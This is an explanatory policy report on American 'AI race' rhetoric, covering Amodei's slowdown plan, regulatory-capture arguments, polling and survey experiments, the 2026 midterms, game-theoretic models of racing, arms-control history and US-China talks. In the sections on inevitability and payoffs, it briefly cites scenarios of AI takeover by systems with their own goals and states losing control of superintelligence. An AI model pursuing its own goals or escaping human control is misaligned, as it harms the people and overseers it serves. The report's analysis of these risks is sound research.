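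Amodei still rejected a general pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." His plan is therefore based on the same rivalry with China that Trump cites against him. Amodei thinks the United States can slow down safely if it keeps China short of chips, but Trump has allowed more chip sales and rejected the slowdown.

The companies' agreement in September did not extend to a law like this. Hours after Amodei published his plan, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but gave government no role in enforcing them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

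### Why a shared aim has not prevented these disputes

A government that wants its AI industry to win does not need every company in it to do well. Biden's chip controls cost Nvidia sales while protecting the American labs that buy its chips. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to supply the military instead. Race talk can therefore bring a government closer to the AI industry as a whole and still lead it into conflict with particular companies, especially those whose competitors will accept the government's terms.

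A government can also keep using the race argument after its earlier advocates have abandoned it. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI could not be slowed down because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Eight months later, when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump gave him much the same answer. Altman, who in 2025 had asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down," was now asking for a slowdown too.

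This counts against the simplest version of the view that race talk serves AI companies. Trump kept his position when the leading laboratories changed theirs, which suggests he was not only repeating what they wanted. But he still had support from Huang, whose company sells chips to nearly all of them, and from investors such as Sacks. The episode shows that the laboratories do not control the race argument, though the industry as a whole may still do so.

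### Whether the companies are seeking to capture regulation

Sacks thinks the companies have not really changed sides. In his view, they want "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Like Cruz, he expects rules to burden small companies most. In October 2025, almost a year before Amodei called for a slowdown, he accused Anthropic of seeking such rules. If he is right, the split over pace was a dispute about who would benefit from government power.

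Sacks adds that the companies have a selfish reason to be cautious, because they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He tells them to slow down if they are worried and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

People who want strict regulation share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves everyone's "commercial advantage" would suit the leading company. Karpf would take the power to set the pace away from people like Amodei, while Sacks would leave the companies to restrain themselves.

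Amodei's plan contains evidence for both readings. The antitrust waiver could let the largest companies agree on how fast to compete, and a power to block training could become a licensing system that newcomers struggle to get through. But Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture regulation would normally want the opposite, as OpenAI did in its 2025 submission to the White House. Limits based on ability would also affect the most advanced developers first, including Anthropic.

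A company that slowed down alone, as Sacks advises, would lose ground to competitors that did not. Sacks recognises this problem for countries, since he believes that the United States would lose its lead if it held back while China did not. A common rule would solve the problem for companies. Sacks could reply that the country loses nothing when one American company overtakes another. That is a fair answer about the national interest, but it does not show that a company asking for a common rule is insincere.

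How the companies act in 2027 should help decide between these readings. Congress will probably consider bills that would let the government block dangerous models and make developers liable for harm. Sacks's reading would look much stronger if the leading companies supported licensing but asked for protection from lawsuits, an override of state laws, or requirements that small developers could not meet. It would look weaker if they supported duties that fell mainly on themselves and accepted lighter ones for newcomers.

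Voluntary restraint will also be useful evidence. Anthropic already has its 14-day speed limit, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Keeping such limits while a competitor pulled ahead would be hard, particularly for Anthropic once it has public shareholders, so doing it would suggest that a company is sincere. Abandoning them would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere company might also give up if nobody else slowed down.

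The government's actions will show how much its talk of competition with China means. If Trump cites the lead over China to veto a safety law while approving sales of still more powerful chips to Chinese companies, concern about the lead will not explain both decisions. The amendments a company requests will reveal more about its position than its public statements, but they may be hard to obtain. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

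## Whether the race argument persuades voters and legislators

Most Americans think it matters that their country leads in AI. When polls make them choose, however, most have repeatedly preferred caution or stricter rules, even at some risk to that lead. The race argument therefore looks weak with voters, but polls of preferences do not show whether it has changed anyone's mind, and researchers have run very few of the experiments that could.

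### An experiment on race messages

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the work. Everyone in this part of the survey read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, while the others each read one of three messages:

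- **Nationalism:** the government should invest much more in AI and work with technology companies to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo by a security official who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI could cause a third world war.
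- **Common humanity:** the same danger, with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a disaster for civilisation but could also do good if people managed it properly.

People then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

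| Message | People | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27 percent, but the share who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent. The 27 percent is probably the relative fall in the average score, on a scale from 2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement. If "don't know" counts as zero, their published responses give an average of 0.54 in the control group and 0.38 after the war-risk message. The drop is about 30 percent, but only 0.16 points on a scale that spans four. In their summary, they write that support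 "slightly decreases."

The nationalist message, which is closest to what politicians and executives say, did not detectably raise support for military AI. But the control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a message to race talk, not the effect of race talk itself. It also measured views on military spending and cooperation, not safety rules, and it took place more than four years before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject.

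There is some evidence that mentioning a rival matters. A Brookings survey from the same year, which Zhang and Dafoe cite, found that support for using AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. But the race argument is easiest to make for weapons, because an enemy's weapon is a direct reason to want one. Privacy laws and safety tests have no such obvious connection to what China does.

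Newer experiments have mostly studied other questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules, which shows what features they prefer but not how they respond to a warning about China. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese citizens evidently do not see AI rules as something only Americans would want, though they have little say over their government's policy.

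### What the polls asked

The most direct evidence on leadership comes from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Both surveys asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI, without presenting a trade-off. Other pollsters made people choose between leading and other priorities. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes several surveys by the pollster Change Research, and TIME published a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI.

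| Poll | Who paid | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | The institute | 1,040 Americans | A careful approach, or being first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Change Research, March 2025 | No outside sponsor named | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, or more competitive American companies | A majority chose stricter rules |
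| RAND, spring 2025 | RAND, from its own income and donations | 2,000 Americans | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | No outside sponsor named | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Pew, June 2026 | Pew | 3,488 adults | Importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important; 34% somewhat |

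RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. That goes further than the survey question allows, because people could give leadership a high score without giving anything up for it. More usefully, RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, even after accounting for sex, age and education, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many people want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about China comes from broader views of that country. If so, a politician who talks about beating China is appealing to a worry that has little to do with AI.

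Pew found that American leadership was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people aged 65 or over but only 26 percent of those under 30. Older people and Republicans are therefore most receptive to the argument, but Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

Only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 33 percent were not sure. Most technical estimates put American models several months ahead. So companies and politicians who warn that regulation would lose America's lead are often speaking to people who don't believe America is ahead. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar pattern in 2018, when they asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Slightly more people rated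 China's as above average or the best in the world.

### Wanting both leadership and strict rules

In March 2025, Change Research found that a majority of voters supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress, and that a majority also preferred stricter rules at home. These answers conflict only if stricter rules would make the country lose its lead. Someone who accepts Scott Alexander's estimate that safety laws would delay American companies by about a week can consistently want both. So can someone who wants leadership for national defence and rules to protect children.

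People also combine goals that experts treat as opposites. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation with China (a correlation of −0.05).

A forced-choice question makes people answer as though caution and speed conflict, even if they doubt it, and the wording then has a lot of influence. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the careful option involved preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The alternative was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. People afraid of China had a good reason to choose caution, and in the same poll 63 percent wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. The result shows that voters wanted protection from misuse, but they may also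 have wanted to compete.

Swartz describes the April 2026 choice more evenly, as stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China." But a potential loss is easier to accept than a certain one, and people who think China is already ahead have little to lose. Even with this warning, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, although their party's leaders often use the race argument.

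Some polls measure support for separate ideas without asking people to choose between them. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that limits on AI and protection for copyright had more support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members stand to gain from copyright protection, commissioned the poll. The result suggests that OpenAI's argument that enforcing copyright could end the race may not persuade the public, but it doesn't show which goal people would choose if the two conflicted.

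The race argument can also persuade many voters even when a majority still supports strict rules. Suppose 80 percent of voters support a safety law when nobody mentions China and 60 percent support it after hearing that it would help China. The law still has a majority, but the argument has changed the minds of one voter in five. To measure this effect, pollsters would need to divide people at random, give only half of them the warning about China, and ask everyone the same question about the law.

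### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates.) Leading the Future, which had promised to oppose policies that help China gain AI superiority, wanted light regulation and a national law overriding state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its main opponent, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

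The most expensive contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

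In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so a good year for Democrats explains part of the result.

Leading the Future had mostly avoided competitive races. According to Bot Mutiny, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Committees that support safe candidates can claim a high success rate without persuading anyone. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this criticism mainly of the cryptocurrency industry. Candidates backed by that industry's largest network won all 74 races in which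 they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Some of the industry's leaders seem to have lost confidence in political spending. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results show that money from opponents of regulation does not reliably win elections. They are much weaker evidence about whether the race argument persuades voters, because a committee may talk about China in Washington and about something else in its advertisements. Researchers could check this by counting how often each network's advertisements mentioned China and comparing support for regulation among voters who saw different advertisements.

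#### Votes on data centres

On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Capital B, a news site, reported that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centres also helped shape some important races for Congress.

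These votes were a practical test of the race argument, because the White House had presented data centres as essential to winning. In nearly every place that voted, the national case did not outweigh the local drawbacks. But these places were not typical, since opponents usually have to be well organised to get a measure on the ballot. Voters may also want America to win the race but want the data centre built elsewhere. The votes provide little evidence about whether people would accept weaker safety rules, which would not raise their electricity bills.

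#### The cancelled White House meeting

Three days after the election, the Trump administration cancelled a meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). The council's members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks co-chairs it. The Washington Examiner's headline linked the cancellation to the "anti-AI midterm results" (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

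That link is only a guess, because the White House gave no reason for cancelling the meeting, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, partly because investors feared that a Democratic Congress would slow AI down. The administration kept the council, and the Energy Department briefly listed 13 November as a new date for the meeting before withdrawing it. The episode is not good evidence that the White House was distancing itself from the industry.

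### Whether officials need the public to agree

The race argument could influence policy without winning over voters. Few people choose a candidate mainly because of AI, so officials can often ignore public opinion about it. Some decisions also depend on very few people. In May 2026, for example, Sacks needed to persuade only Trump when he telephoned him about the testing order.

Legislators' votes are hard to interpret. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws, for example, but this does not show how many senators found the warnings about China convincing, because senators also vote out of party loyalty, as part of deals on other subjects, or under pressure from their own states.

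Hearing records can show how often legislators mention China and who mentioned it first, but not whether anyone changed their mind. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race," he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations," as Abiri notes. He said this before any witness had spoken, so he was making the argument rather than responding to it.

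Surveys of officials come closer to measuring legislators' views, though the best ones cover local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the most likely reason for the change. Talk of an AI race was already common by then, but these officials' support for regulation evidently grew anyway.

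But local officials rarely hear from national lobbyists, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. When Hatz and colleagues asked about AI and international conflict, 26 percent answered "don't know." Members of Congress receive security briefings and campaign money, so the race argument might affect them differently.

### How to test the argument on legislators

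State legislators would be the best people to study, because there are about 7,400 of them and they vote on real AI bills. Researchers could send them all the same description of an AI safety bill and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would read only the description. The second would also read that the bill would slow American companies and help China, and the third would also read that it would slow American companies and eliminate jobs in the state. All the legislators would then say how likely they were to vote for the bill.

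A warning about China is also a warning about economic harm, and the message about jobs helps separate the two. If both messages reduced support equally, legislators would be responding to the economic harm, and mentioning a foreign rival would add nothing. If the China message reduced support much more, race talk would have an effect of its own. Comparing the parties would also show whether race talk mainly affects people who already dislike regulation.

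Each group would need about 400 replies for a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, so roughly one legislator in six would have to answer personally rather than pass the survey to an assistant. Researchers should also track how the same people vote on similar bills over the next year, since a legislator may agree with a message in a survey and forget it before the vote.

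Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for this design. The closest substitute is to study how members respond to a sudden Chinese success, because they don't control when it happens. Researchers could compare which AI bills members sponsored in the weeks before and after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. But it would be hard to separate Kimi K3's effect from that of the letter on pacing AI, which AI company employees published less than two weeks later.

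## Whether race talk makes AI development seem inevitable

Pollsters who found that Americans preferred caution to speed did not ask whether respondents thought anyone could slow AI down. Someone who would like a slowdown may see no point in supporting one if they expect China to carry on. Critics argue that race talk spreads the belief that nobody can slow AI down, and that governments then make it true by acting on it. These are separate claims, because people could believe that a race is unavoidable without causing one. Governments could also race for reasons unrelated to what anyone said.

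### "If we don't, they will"

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that a new "common sense" about AI makes the technology seem to have its own momentum, so its current path looks inevitable. Race talk contributes by treating prosperity and national security as one goal, which makes AI companies look "too strategically important" to fail.

The institute objects to a particular path, in which a few companies build ever larger systems with government help. Even if advanced AI were inevitable, it would not follow that those companies must build it on their own terms. A politician who talks of a race America must win assumes only that somebody will build the technology, and thinks that choices about permits, chips and rules will decide who leads.

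The usual argument for that assumption is "if we don't, they will", which leaves most of its premises unstated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or probably will. The argument also depends on premises beyond these four.

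The argument that "they will" build AGI if American companies don't assumes that both would build the same thing. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies spend heavily on data centres. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must interact with the physical world. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use rather than an endpoint to reach first. Some Chinese companies do want AGI in the American sense, so the assumption has some basis, but Chinese developers are pursuing several different projects.

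The slogan also assumes that American restraint would not change what China does. If Chinese leaders would race only because they expected the United States to, American restraint could prevent the outcome the slogan presents as certain.

Finally, the slogan assumes that a hurried victory is better than a defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including misuse, a preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI with its own goals. In some of these scenarios both countries lose, an outcome the slogan leaves out.

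There is little direct evidence that race talk makes people think AI is unstoppable. The AI Now Institute analysed what companies and officials say, not what their listeners believe. Some of the best-known users of race talk evidently don't think a race to superintelligence is unavoidable. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who took out the advertisement about winning "the AI War", wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Within eight months in 2026, Dario Amodei went from thinking that nobody could slow AI to asking for a slowdown, while the talk around him stayed much the same. At least among people who work on AI, the belief seems easier to give up than the institute's account suggests.

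### How the belief could come true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, made an early attempt to separate the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would rise, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. But they accepted that the talk also reflected real changes, as research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

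Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes. He called the story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how this could happen. A state that starts racing may convince its rival that racing is the only protection against being dominated. Starting to race also makes the rival more likely to conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the two could never both hold back. In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall applied the argument to China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warning that American talk could "goad Beijing into a contest."

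These four works support one another less than four independent studies would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped write two of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the other two, and the newer papers rely partly on his reading of Chinese policy. The process the four works describe is plausible, but whether talk could start a race depends on what each state stands to gain.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. If both restrain, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

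Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to the other showing restraint. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3.

A state that puts the probability of its rival holding back at 0.8 expects 3.2 points from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. Now suppose the technology and both states' aims stay the same, but the state's politicians and newspapers spend a year warning that the rival is racing, and its estimate falls to 0.5. It now expects 2 points from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. The rival notices, lowers its own estimate and races too. Each state ends up with 2 points instead of 4, and the people who gave the warning can cite the rival's programme as proof that they were right.

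Talk has this effect only with certain payoffs. Suppose a state that races alone gets 5 points instead of 3, and *p* is the probability that the other state holds back. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint. Warnings about the rival make no difference in this case, because each state will race even if it is sure the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing even though both would be better off if both held back.

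Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar numbers. They first represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then change the payoffs as they make their objections. The table compares their versions with the example. Its last row raises their payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 4 to show the effect a modest benefit from cooperation would have.

| Version | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | When restraint is better |
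|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | *p* above 2/3 |
| Example with a bigger prize | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Never |
| The case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Never |
| After the objections | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Never; equal if *p* is 1 |
| With a benefit from cooperation | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | *p* above 1/2 |

They lower the payoff from a joint race because haste makes catastrophe more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. They lower the payoff from racing alone because a slight lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A rival that fell behind could steal the leading model or attack the data centre where it runs. AI that rapidly improved itself might produce a bigger lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stayed in control.

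They overstate what these objections show. They write that racing "is no longer the dominant strategy" once a state gets 3 points whether it races alone or both restrain. But on those numbers racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with even the slightest doubt about its rival should race. They do ask readers to pay attention to the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, and they go on to argue that cooperation has further benefits, on which their case for restraint depends heavily.

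The dispute over race talk is therefore partly about payoffs. Someone who blames talk for a race has to think that racing alone is worth no more than shared restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, has reason to think that talk matters much less. But he also takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously, so even he might favor restraint in some circumstances. If a state that won the 5-point prize had a one-in-four chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, racing alone would be worth only 3.75 points. Restraint would then make sense for a state that was about 90 percent sure its rival would hold back too.

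The example also leaves out that real governments can race a little or a lot, and that private companies make many of the decisions in the United States. It still shows why people who agree about the facts of Chinese policy can disagree about whether race talk is dangerous.

### The missile gap

The false alarm over a "missile gap" grew after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and American officials feared the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

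By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four, and the United States already had several times as many. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew the missile gap was false. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles.

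The mistaken belief helped start the American build-up but cannot explain why it continued. Pressure from the air force and Congress probably mattered more by then. Soviet leaders were responding to missiles they could count and to their retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962, not just to American speeches. If race talk works the same way today, it probably affects a rival mainly by changing what the speaker's own government builds or forbids.

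### How people in China reacted to the Action Plan

The most direct report of a Chinese reaction to American race talk is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

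This is one person's remark, and people who want safety rules have an interest in blaming Washington when they lose an argument. The remark also describes weaker support for such rules in China, not a decision to speed up AI development. Still, critics describe a similar effect in the United States, where they say supporters of safety rules have to explain why the rules would not help China.

Official Chinese plans show little sign of a larger reaction. The AI+ Initiative came out the month after the Action Plan, so it was probably too far along to be changed in response. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is more useful evidence because officials had several months to change it, and it takes a cautious approach to AGI. A secret programme would not appear in it, however.

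Race talk has also made it harder for Americans to work with China. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within weeks he described plans for official talks with China.

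### What rivals have agreed not to build

States have sometimes, but not always, managed to hold back from technologies that a rival might develop. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, the talks failed, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Soviet leaders had expanded their programme after seeing what the bomb did to Hiroshima, so they needed little persuasion from American speeches.

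The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was more successful. Each superpower accepted tight limits on defences against the other's missiles, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Defensive sites needed large radars that satellites could see, so a state that cheated would probably have been caught before it gained much. Each side therefore had good reason to expect the other to comply.

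Biological weapons are a more awkward case. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran an enormous programme. "If we don't, they will" turned out to be true, but American restraint was still sensible because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and would have gained little from having biological ones.

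AI is harder to restrain than any of these technologies because it brings profits as well as military power and is hard to detect by satellite. A ban on one dangerous use is therefore more realistic than a ban on development. States can also reduce a shared danger without giving anything up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The same reasoning supports sharing some AI safety research, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

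### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their governments discussed AI around each meeting. After the first, in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had given no date for the dialogue and the United States had not yet issued a similar statement.

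The US and China held further talks on trade and AI in September, which CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described as preparation for Xi's visit to Washington that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments agreed at that summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, in addition to setting up the hotline for AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails.

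In November, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and Joe Biden had made a similar agreement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new one seems broader, but Bessent applied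 it first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions", and he did not explain how either country would verify the other's compliance.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead.

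The talks therefore show that two governments can describe AI as a race and still agree on some limits. Neither gives up much by keeping a person involved in a decision to attack or by warning the other about an accident. They have not agreed to anything that would slow AI development, and Trump thinks the United States has something to lose by slowing down. Xi's support for coordination is also easy to overrate, since a country that is behind would benefit if the country ahead slowed down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

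### The realist reply

Realists in international relations argue that rivalry comes from power and mistrust rather than words. No world government protects states from one another, and no state can be sure what another intends or will intend in ten years. A cautious government therefore prepares for what its rival could do. On this view, American officials talk about a race because China can build advanced AI, and they would compete even if they never called it one.

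The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies similar reasoning to AGI. It argues that the advantage of being first would be so large that each side has an incentive to deploy an unsafe system before the other can. Washington and Beijing could both understand the danger and still fear the other's success more. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with a very large reward for racing while the other side holds back. For this reason, the article also questions whether deterrence could stop the race, as Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might work for a while, until better algorithms and hardware let states make progress without large data centres that a rival could attack.

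History gives realists some support. Stalin responded to an actual bomb, and Kennedy kept building missiles after learning that the missile gap was false. But the realist argument assumes that each side has a reasonable idea of the other's power, and AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that tests of AI's abilities are often inaccurate. When officials cannot see what a rival has, they depend more on what journalists, companies and intelligence agencies tell them, so talk has more influence. The same uncertainty makes promises of restraint harder to check, which realists can cite as another reason for rivals to mistrust each other.

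Even on a realist view, governments may be able to slow AI. Inspections that reliably detected secret projects would make each side more confident that the other was complying, and penalties for cheating would reduce the benefit of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend both, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to work. Without such measures, a change of tone in Washington or Beijing would probably not be enough to reassure the other government if it believed AI could provide a decisive advantage.

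### What would show that talk changed China's conduct

American leaders' talk of a race usually coincides with policy changes or new models. If China starts a large state AGI programme, its leaders may be reacting to a speech, a new chip restriction or a more powerful American model. The best test would be a period in which American leaders talked much more about winning but the US imposed no new controls and released no major model. If China decided to accelerate soon afterwards, that would be good evidence that the talk mattered, especially if internal documents cited it.

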